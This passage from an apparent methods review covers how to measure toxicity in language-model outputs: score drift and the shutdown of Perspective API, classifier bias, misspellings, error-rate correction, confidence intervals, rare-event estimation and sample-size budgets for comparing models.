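In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which dates from 2020, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% reduction, although the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

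In April the researchers rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in HELM, a public comparison then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 models, but this led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. A Microsoft model dropped two places even though its toxic fraction stayed at 0.096. Many models had such similar toxic fractions that small changes in a few of them reordered others. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so the study casts more doubt on fine distinctions in the ranking than on broad ones.

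The damage can be worse when a paper copies old scores. UDDIA, a method for making generated text less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. When the same outputs were rescored a few months later, the result was 0.236. A new method that produced identical text would therefore have appeared to score almost 0.1 lower than UDDIA's published result.

Rescoring the outputs but keeping the old labels for the prompts causes a subtler error. Thousands of prompts that count as toxic under the old scores are mild under the new ones, and they pull down the toxic group's average. Moving them to the non-toxic group would raise that group's average too, because they are still harsher than most prompts there. Both groups therefore look less toxic than they would if the tester had also rescored the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found this pattern in the models that Gehman and colleagues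 had tested, especially for toxic prompts.

### Circular use and uneven coverage

Many researchers used Perspective API both to improve a model and to measure the improvement. Gehman and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-2 further on the 2% of documents that Perspective API rated least toxic. They then used the same API to score the model's outputs, which were rated much less toxic than before. Some of that improvement was surely real, but a model trained this way also learns to avoid text that the API wrongly rates as toxic.

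The best-documented bias in toxicity classifiers is against African American English. Several studies have found that Perspective API and similar classifiers rate it as more toxic than other English. If a developer filters training data with such a classifier, the model trains on less of the dialect and probably writes less of it. When the same classifier then scores the model's outputs, this loss registers as a reduction in toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a tool should never both label the training data and grade the resulting model.

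Jigsaw published early evidence that its own model gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Lees and colleagues found traces of this problem in Jigsaw's later multilingual model. For some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

Coverage of insults is also uneven across languages. In one test the review cites, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Because Jigsaw didn't publish who labelled the data, outsiders could measure such gaps but not trace their causes.

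### The closure and the alternatives

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for the Perspective API and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to reproduce a Perspective API score or use it to score a new model's outputs.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Its main use will be to let testers run a new scorer on the same texts and compare its labels with those of Perspective API's last versions. Close agreement would help researchers interpret older papers, but it wouldn't show that the new scorer is accurate.

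The review considers three kinds of replacement, without running tests of its own:

| Alternative | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open, so a tester can keep a copy | Trained on Jigsaw's data; covers seven languages |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free to use | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| Open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma | The tester supplies the definition | Results depend on a prompt that few people version or publish |

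Detoxify rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, according to its documentation. OpenAI's endpoint has 13 fixed categories, and using it would again make testers depend on one company, which caused the current problem. The review's objection to guard models is the easiest to address, because a tester can save the weights and publish the exact prompt. Suau and colleagues replaced Perspective API in 2024 because they couldn't keep its version from changing. They chose the open classifier that had agreed with Perspective most closely, but it was also trained on Jigsaw's data and so probably shares some of Perspective's errors.

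### How misspellings distort scores

It is hard for a scorer to catch misspelled insults without also flagging harmless words that resemble insults. A word list that contains "idiot" misses "idi0t" if it requires an exact match. If it allows one changed character, it catches "idi0t" but also flags "idiom". Classifiers have a similar trade-off, because they receive a disguised word as unfamiliar tokens and have to estimate its toxicity from those pieces.

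Both errors appear among the prompts whose scores changed most in the rescoring study. A prompt containing a respelled version of a strong swear word scored only 0.21 in 2020 but 0.91 in 2023. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01 over the same period, and the score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some of the prompts classed as toxic in the original experiments were therefore not toxic.

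Lees and colleagues measured how disguised letters affect toxicity detection. They replaced each letter in a set of English comments, with a chosen probability, by a symbol or string that people would still recognise. All four models they tested got worse as the probability rose from 0 to 50%. Their own model, which reads raw bytes instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, did best at every level of disguise. Jigsaw deployed a larger version in December 2021, at first only for ten newly added languages.

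The losses can be much larger outside English. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, disguised Korean sentences in ways that native speakers use online, such as swapping similar sounds or similar-looking characters. They tested a multilingual toxicity classifier before and after different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | F1 on ordinary text | F1 on disguised text |
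|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary Korean examples | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Disguised Korean examples | 96.3 | 89.6 |

Training on ordinary examples made the classifier excellent on ordinary text but slightly worse on disguised text, so a high score on a standard test is weak evidence that a classifier can handle misspelled outputs. Training on disguised examples largely solved the problem, at least for the disguises the researchers included. Small classifiers trained this way performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, or better.

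Scoring errors can be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose a model writes toxic text 10% of the time whether or not the prompts contain typing errors, but copies the careless spelling into its replies. A scorer might catch 80% of ordinary toxic outputs but only 50% of misspelled ones. If it also flags 2% of harmless outputs, it reports a toxicity rate of 9.8% for the ordinary prompts and 6.8% for the prompts with typing errors. Toxicity appears to have fallen by almost a third, but the model wrote toxic text just as often and the scorer missed more of it.

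### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

Two numbers describe a scorer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of toxic outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. For 10,000 outputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 160 | 40 | 200 |
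| Harmless | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

The scorer flags about 3.6% of outputs as toxic when only 2% are, and 55% of its flags are false. The scorer is fairly accurate, but harmless outputs are so much more common than toxic ones that a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

If π is the true rate, the observed rate q is:

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

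Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78 = 2%.

The correction matters even when one scorer has the same error rates on both models being compared. The observed rates will rank the models correctly but misstate the ratio between their true rates. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the observed rate falls from 3.6% to 2.8%, a drop of only 22%.

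The formula becomes unreliable when toxic text is rare. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the corrected rate to 0.7% (if the tester assumes 97%) or 3.2% (if the tester assumes 99%). An error in sensitivity matters less, since assuming 70% gives 2.3% and assuming 90% gives 1.8%. Estimating specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelling. If people check 200 harmless outputs and find that the scorer flagged four, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. At 95%, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. This happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed rate of false flags, and it means the tester can't use the data to distinguish the model's true rate from zero.

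When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the scorer flags toxic and harmless outputs at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, and no calculation can recover the true rate. When the sum is just above 1, the formula gives an estimate but magnifies small errors in q.

Error rates measured in one setting may also be wrong for another. Perspective API's specificity on GPT-3.5's text would have been a badly wrong estimate of its specificity on GPT-4's. Rates measured on ordinary outputs can't be relied on for outputs that an automatic search selected for their high scores. The formula also treats human labels as the truth, so if raters disagree about what counts as toxic, the corrected rate is only the rate according to the raters who labeled the outputs.

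The formula corrects a toxic fraction but not a toxicity probability, where each extra output adds another chance of a false flag, as in an automatic search. If the scorer independently flagged 2% of the outputs from a model that never writes anything toxic, the model would have a toxicity probability of 40% with 25 outputs per prompt. GPT-2's published figure after non-toxic openings was 48%. The scorer's actual errors were probably not independent, because a harmless phrase that triggers it can recur in many outputs for the same prompt, and that would lower the 40%. Still, false flags may account for a substantial part of such figures. When Gehman and colleagues checked 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with Perspective API on only 80% of them, compared with 88% for human-written web documents.

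Two papers develop more careful statistical methods for imperfect judges and test them on toxicity data. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures how often different procedures wrongly pass or fail a model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the true rate by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. In one of the second paper's set-ups, the judge receives the comment, an existing "safe" or "unsafe" label, and a warning that the label may be wrong. The judge may copy the label's mistakes, so a tester who wants an independent second opinion should leave the label out.

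### A scoring procedure

1. Write down the definition of toxicity and choose a scorer that fits it. Decide in advance how to treat friendly swearing, quotations and refusals that repeat an insult. For a language-model judge, publish the full instructions and settings.

2. Fix the scorer's version. If possible, use a model with public weights and keep a copy. If you have to use a hosted service, record the date of every request. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever you add a model. If the control scores change, rescore everything.

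3. Draw a random sample of outputs for each model and each prompt condition, such as ordinary, toxic and misspelled prompts. Include outputs that the scorer passed as well as ones it flagged, since otherwise you can't estimate what it misses. If you sample the two groups at different rates, weight the results accordingly.

4. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the scores, and report how often they agree. Show them the prompt as well as the output. For other languages, use native speakers. Limit how much abusive text each person reads, because long exposure can harm their mental health.

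5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition. Report the raw rate next to the corrected one, with a margin of error that reflects the size of the labelled sample. If the corrected rate is negative or the margin includes zero, say so instead of publishing a single figure.

6. Keep every prompt, output, token sequence and score, and publish them where privacy and safety allow. When you compare your results with an older paper, rescore its prompts and outputs with your own scorer. If its outputs are not available, don't put its published figure in the same table as yours.

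## Working out how many samples are needed

After choosing the prompts, decoding settings and scorer, a tester has to decide how many outputs to collect. With too few, a chance difference can look like an improvement. Collecting a very large number can be wasteful if most of the outputs come from the same few prompts.

### Three kinds of efficiency

Testers can measure a method's yield as toxic outputs per item of test data, per model query, or per hour of computing. Improving one can make another worse, as Kuchnik and colleagues' insult tests with ReLM show. The wider search took about two minutes per passage in the prompted test and about five seconds in the unprompted one.

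| Wider search | Passages covered | Hours | Successful passages | Successes per 100 passages | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Just over 150 | 5 | About 137 | 91 | 27 |
| Unprompted | 2,807 | 4 | About 225 | 8 | 56 |

The prompted test had about 11 times as many successes per passage, but the unprompted test had twice as many per hour. The successes aren't quite equivalent, because in the unprompted test the model had to produce the whole passage and not just the insult at the end.

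Counting by query can also be misleading. In Kuchnik and colleagues' web-address experiment, ReLM and the longest ordinary samples had similar success rates per attempt (27% and 25%), but ReLM found roughly 50 times as many real pages per hour.

The relevant measure of efficiency is how well a method uses whichever resource is scarce. That resource may be offensive passages in a language with little online text, queries to a commercial service that charges for each one, or hours on a tester's own computer.

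### The margin of error on a toxic fraction

If n independent outputs have a toxic fraction p, the usual 95% interval for the model's true rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 26 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, the estimated rate is 2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.0 percentage points. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

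The formula works badly when there are only a few toxic outputs. For two in 100, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For two toxic outputs in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

When toxic text is rare, precision depends much more on how many toxic outputs the tester has seen than on the total number of outputs. The tester needs about 96 toxic outputs to reduce the margin of error to a fifth of the rate. Finding that many takes about 3,600 outputs in total if the rate is 2.6%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

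Finding no toxic outputs at all still provides some information. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n sampled outputs is toxic, the 95% upper limit on the rate of toxic outputs is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, the limit is about 1%. After a million, it is three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 toxic replies a day from a chatbot that writes a billion replies a day. The rule assumes that the scorer catches every toxic output. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3.75/n.

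### Why 25 outputs from one prompt are not 25 independent trials

Suppose a tester collects 25 outputs for each of 40 prompts, for a total of 1,000. If each prompt either always or never leads to toxic text, every output after the first for a given prompt adds no information, so the tester has only 40 pieces of evidence about how the model responds to prompts in general.

Real prompts are less extreme. Outputs for the same prompt are independent draws from that prompt's own distribution, so they are fine for estimating the rate for that prompt. They are not independent evidence about the average over all prompts, because they share whatever makes that prompt harmless or provocative. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. For toxic-or-not labels, it is:

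ρ = variance of the toxic rate between prompts / (p(1 − p))

The correlation is 0 if every prompt has the same toxic rate and 1 if each prompt either always or never leads to toxic text. For example, with an average rate of 2.6%, the correlation is 0.2 if 12% of prompts lead to toxic text 22% of the time and the rest never do.

To see the effect on precision, let σ² be the variance of a single label. The sum of m labels from one prompt has m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

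(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor in the second pair of brackets is called the design effect. With 25 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. A test with 1,000 prompts therefore produces 25,000 outputs that are worth only 25,000 / 5.8, or about 4,300, independent ones. At a toxic rate of 2.6%, different designs compare as follows:

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Worth in independent outputs | 95% margin, in points |
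|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,778 | ±0.59 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 | 4,310 | ±0.48 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 4,808 | ±0.45 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 13,889 | ±0.26 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 | ±0.20 |

Treating the 25,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts as independent would give a margin of ±0.20 points, when the correct margin is ±0.48. Going from 25 outputs per prompt to 100 barely narrows the margin, because at this correlation the outputs from one prompt can never provide more information than 1/ρ = 5 independent outputs.

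The easiest way to get the margin of error right is to calculate each prompt's toxic share and treat the 1,000 shares as the data. The margin is 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √1,000, and it accounts for the correlation between samples from the same prompt. A prompt and its misspelled or retokenized versions belong in one group, as do prompts cut from the same web page.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, and a tester should estimate the real value from a pilot. For AI agents, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend publishing the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy, so that readers can separate differences between tasks from inconsistency on the same task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the total variance to repeated sampling from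 the same model and prompt. That suggests fairly strong correlations, but the rest of the variance includes differences between models, and creativity scores may behave differently from toxicity labels.

Sampling many outputs per prompt makes sense when the prompt is the unit of interest. A toxicity probability is defined using k outputs for each prompt, and its margin of error depends on the number of prompts. A result of 48% from 1,000 prompts has a margin of about ±3 points.

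### Oversampling toxic prompts

A random sample of what users type may contain very few toxic messages, even though those messages cause much of the toxic output. Suppose that 2% of messages are toxic, and that a model gives a toxic reply to 40% of these and to 0.5% of the others. Its overall rate is:

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 1.29%

The tester can afford 10,000 prompts with one output each. A random sample would contain about 200 toxic prompts, but the tester can deliberately include more of them and then weight each group's rate by its real share of messages:

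| Design | Toxic prompts | Other prompts | Raw toxic fraction | Reweighted rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | 9,800 | 1.3% | 1.29% | ±0.22 |
| Equal groups | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20.3% | 1.29% | ±0.19 |
| Best split | 1,240 | 8,760 | 5.4% | 1.29% | ±0.15 |

Equal groups would give a toxic fraction almost 16 times the true rate without reweighting. Reweighting makes every design estimate the same quantity, and the best split does so as precisely as a random sample of about 20,000. The best split makes each group's number of prompts proportional to its share of messages times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's toxic rate. Equal groups are less precise than the best split because half of their prompts come from 2% of the messages, but they are better for studying the toxic prompts themselves.

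The estimate of 1.29% depends on the weights. If toxic messages actually make up 4% of the total, the overall rate is 2.08%, and sampling more outputs will not correct the error. A tester should therefore spend part of the budget on measuring how common each group is.

### Why the results of a search can't be reweighted

The same principle applies to single prompts as well as groups. If users type a prompt x with probability p(x), and the tester selects it with probability q(x), then weighting its result by p(x) / q(x) corrects for the selection. The tester can't calculate this weight without knowing q(x).

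An adaptive search almost never provides q(x), because the chance that it reaches a particular prompt depends on the seeds, every earlier rewrite, and which replies scored well. Calculating q(x) would require adding up the probabilities of all the routes the search could have taken to that prompt. Weighting also cannot account for prompts that the search would never try. If 30 of a search's 50 prompts led to toxic replies, the rate among users could be one in ten or one in a billion.

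Search results can still help with estimation indirectly. If most of the successful prompts involve arguments about football, for example, the tester can measure how often real messages do too, draw a fresh random sample of those messages, and use that sample as one group in a reweighted estimate.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

When toxic outputs are too rare to count, testers can sample from a different distribution in which they are common, as long as they can calculate the weights. Statisticians call this importance sampling. For k outputs drawn from a substitute model q instead of the original model p, the estimate is:

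rate ≈ (1/k) × Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), adding up the toxic outputs only

Suppose half of the substitute's outputs are toxic, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Every toxic output then has a weight of 0.0002, and the original model's estimated rate of toxic outputs is 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. In 500 outputs from the substitute, the tester would see about 250 toxic ones. The original model would have a 5% chance of producing at least one in 500 attempts. Real weights vary a lot, so the gain in practice is smaller.

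In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to harmful replies from five small instruction-tuned models, using altered copies of the models as substitutes. They first showed that one output per request is not enough. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but with 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

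The automatic judge's mistakes could account for some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. Olmo's figure is too low for the judge to have been that unreliable on its replies, but the judge may make more mistakes on other models' replies.

The researchers report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The evidence is weakest at the lowest rates because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only one harmful reply on average at a rate of one in 10,000. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 would give a 95% interval for the rate of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also excluded requests whose reference value was zero.

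Importance sampling has another weakness that is hard to detect. If the original model produces a kind of toxic output that the substitute rarely produces, most runs will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. The method also requires the model's weights.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method that needs only a model's continuations. It repeatedly cuts a text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep endings with more extreme scores. A statistical correction then recovers the original probabilities. They tested it on a very small model trained on children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. Using roughly 400 million tokens for a single prompt, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could with about the same number of tokens.

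Each text in this procedure is an edited version of the one before, so the samples are correlated, like outputs for the same prompt. Dorman and colleagues therefore resample whole chains of texts when they calculate intervals. Even so, doubling the length of the chains changed some of their estimates for the rarest texts by nearly 100%. To measure toxicity, the method would need a score that rises gradually, because a label that is almost always "harmless" doesn't show which edits bring a text closer to being toxic.

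### Rare inputs

The methods of Angell and Dorman hold the prompt fixed and look for rare outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead used greedy decoding and estimated how often a random prompt makes the model produce a particular token. They used three tiny models and eight artificial sources of prompts, such as random English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and source. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

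Two methods used importance sampling, guided by the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input would affect the output) towards prompts more likely to produce the target output. A third method split the model's internal state for each prompt into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones without a search for such prompts. All three methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

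Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, make a strong objection to that ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable prompt and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros, but a tester with a real model doesn't have those probabilities.

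Without that adjustment, the best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method did best on two of the three models and about tied on the other when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The method that recombines internal states did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer overestimates.

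These methods are not ready for measuring toxicity. The experiments cover only single tokens, and a tester could find a single offensive token with a word list. The true probabilities are also uncertain for very rare tokens, because 4.3 billion prompts would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A product may receive a thousand times as many prompts as its developer tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of those prompts will be. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the number of prompts. In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this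 invented example the factor is two thirds:

| Number of prompts | Highest rate for any prompt | −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) | 2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | 1.33 |
| 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) | 0.89 |

The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They found that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

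In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt instead. It correctly predicted whether the highest rate would pass 50% in three cases out of four.

The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. This may no longer hold if users learn which prompts elicit toxic output or start using the model for something new. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's rate by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with one wording per request may miss the worst cases. Their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but they had split a pool of 25 rewordings per request at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up on both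 sides of the split. That makes forecasting easier than it would be for new requests.

### A cheap scorer for everything, a good one for a sample

Accurate scoring can cost more than generating the text. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, combine a cheap scorer's results on many outputs with an expensive scorer's results on a few. Their estimate is:

λ × (cheap, large set) + [(expensive, small set) − λ × (cheap, small set)]

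Suppose the cheap scorer gives an average toxicity of 0.30 on 2,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs, its average is 0.28 and the expensive scorer's is 0.20. The cheap scorer is therefore about 0.08 too high, and with λ = 1 the combined estimate is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The method sets λ from the data. If the cheap scorer is useless, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the expensive scores.

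How much this saves depends on the correlation r between the two scorers. For n outputs with both scores and N with only the cheap one, the best λ multiplies the variance of a plain average by:

1 − r² / (1 + n/N)

With 200 and 2,000 outputs and a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.42, so the 200 expensive scores give about as precise an estimate as 480 would on their own. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 260.

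Statisticians already had methods like this for plain averages. QuEst extends them to other parts of the distribution, such as the average score of the most toxic 25% of outputs. Deng and colleagues tested that case on eight chat models, using prompts that people had written to provoke them. The scorer that needed more compute was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the other, with 8 billion, scored 2,000 outputs. Over 1,000 trials, QuEst ranked the chat models more accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model's scores alone, and it had lower error on the one they examined in detail. It helped most where the two scorers agreed closely.

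The small set has to be a random sample from the same source as the large one. If it contained only suspicious outputs, the correction would be invalid. The outputs should also be independent, so a tester who collects 25 per prompt would need to adjust the intervals to account for outputs that share a prompt. The method corrects scores only towards the ratings of the scorer used only on the small set. In this experiment, the larger Llama model's ratings were treated as the true toxicity, but a tester could use human ratings instead.

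### A budget for comparing two models

A company wants to know whether its new model writes less toxic text than its old one in response to ordinary messages. The old model's rate is about 2.6%, and the company would switch if the new rate were 1.6%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of independent outputs it needs from each model is:

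n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Here n = 7.84 × 0.0411 / 0.0001, or about 3,220.

Suppose that it costs $1 to collect a message, remove personal details and check it, and $0.02 to generate and score an output. Both models receive the same prompts. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.2, these designs all provide the required precision:

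| Outputs per prompt, per model | Prompts | Total outputs, both models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,220 | 6,440 | $3,349 |
| 5 | 1,159 | 11,592 | $1,391 |
| 10 | 902 | 18,032 | $1,263 |
| 25 | 747 | 37,352 | $1,494 |

Ten outputs per prompt is cheapest. In general, the best number is √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], where a is the cost of a prompt and b is the cost of one output from each model. If prompts were free, one output per prompt would be best.

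The company should first run a pilot, perhaps with 100 prompts, to check the correlation. If it were 0.4, the test would need about 1,480 prompts with ten outputs each.

Using the same prompts for both models may reduce the number of prompts needed. A prompt that elicits toxic text from one model often elicits it from the other, and subtracting the two rates prompt by prompt removes some of that shared variation. If the two models' per-prompt rates had a correlation of 0.5, about 590 prompts would be enough. The company can also estimate this correlation from the pilot.

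Scoring errors, by contrast, increase the number of samples needed. With a scorer that catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the company would observe rates of about 4.0% and 3.2%. The difference between the rates is smaller and the background noise is greater, so n rises from 3,220 to about 9,000. If the within-prompt correlation stayed the same, the cost would rise to about $3,540. It would be worth paying up to 12 cents more per output for a scorer that made no mistakes.

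The company should choose the number of prompts before the main test starts. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it will report false differences more than 5% of the time. After the test, it subtracts the new model's toxic share from the old model's for each prompt and averages the differences. The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the result is 0.4 ± 0.7 percentage points, the new model could be more than a point better or slightly worse, and the company would need a larger test to find out which.
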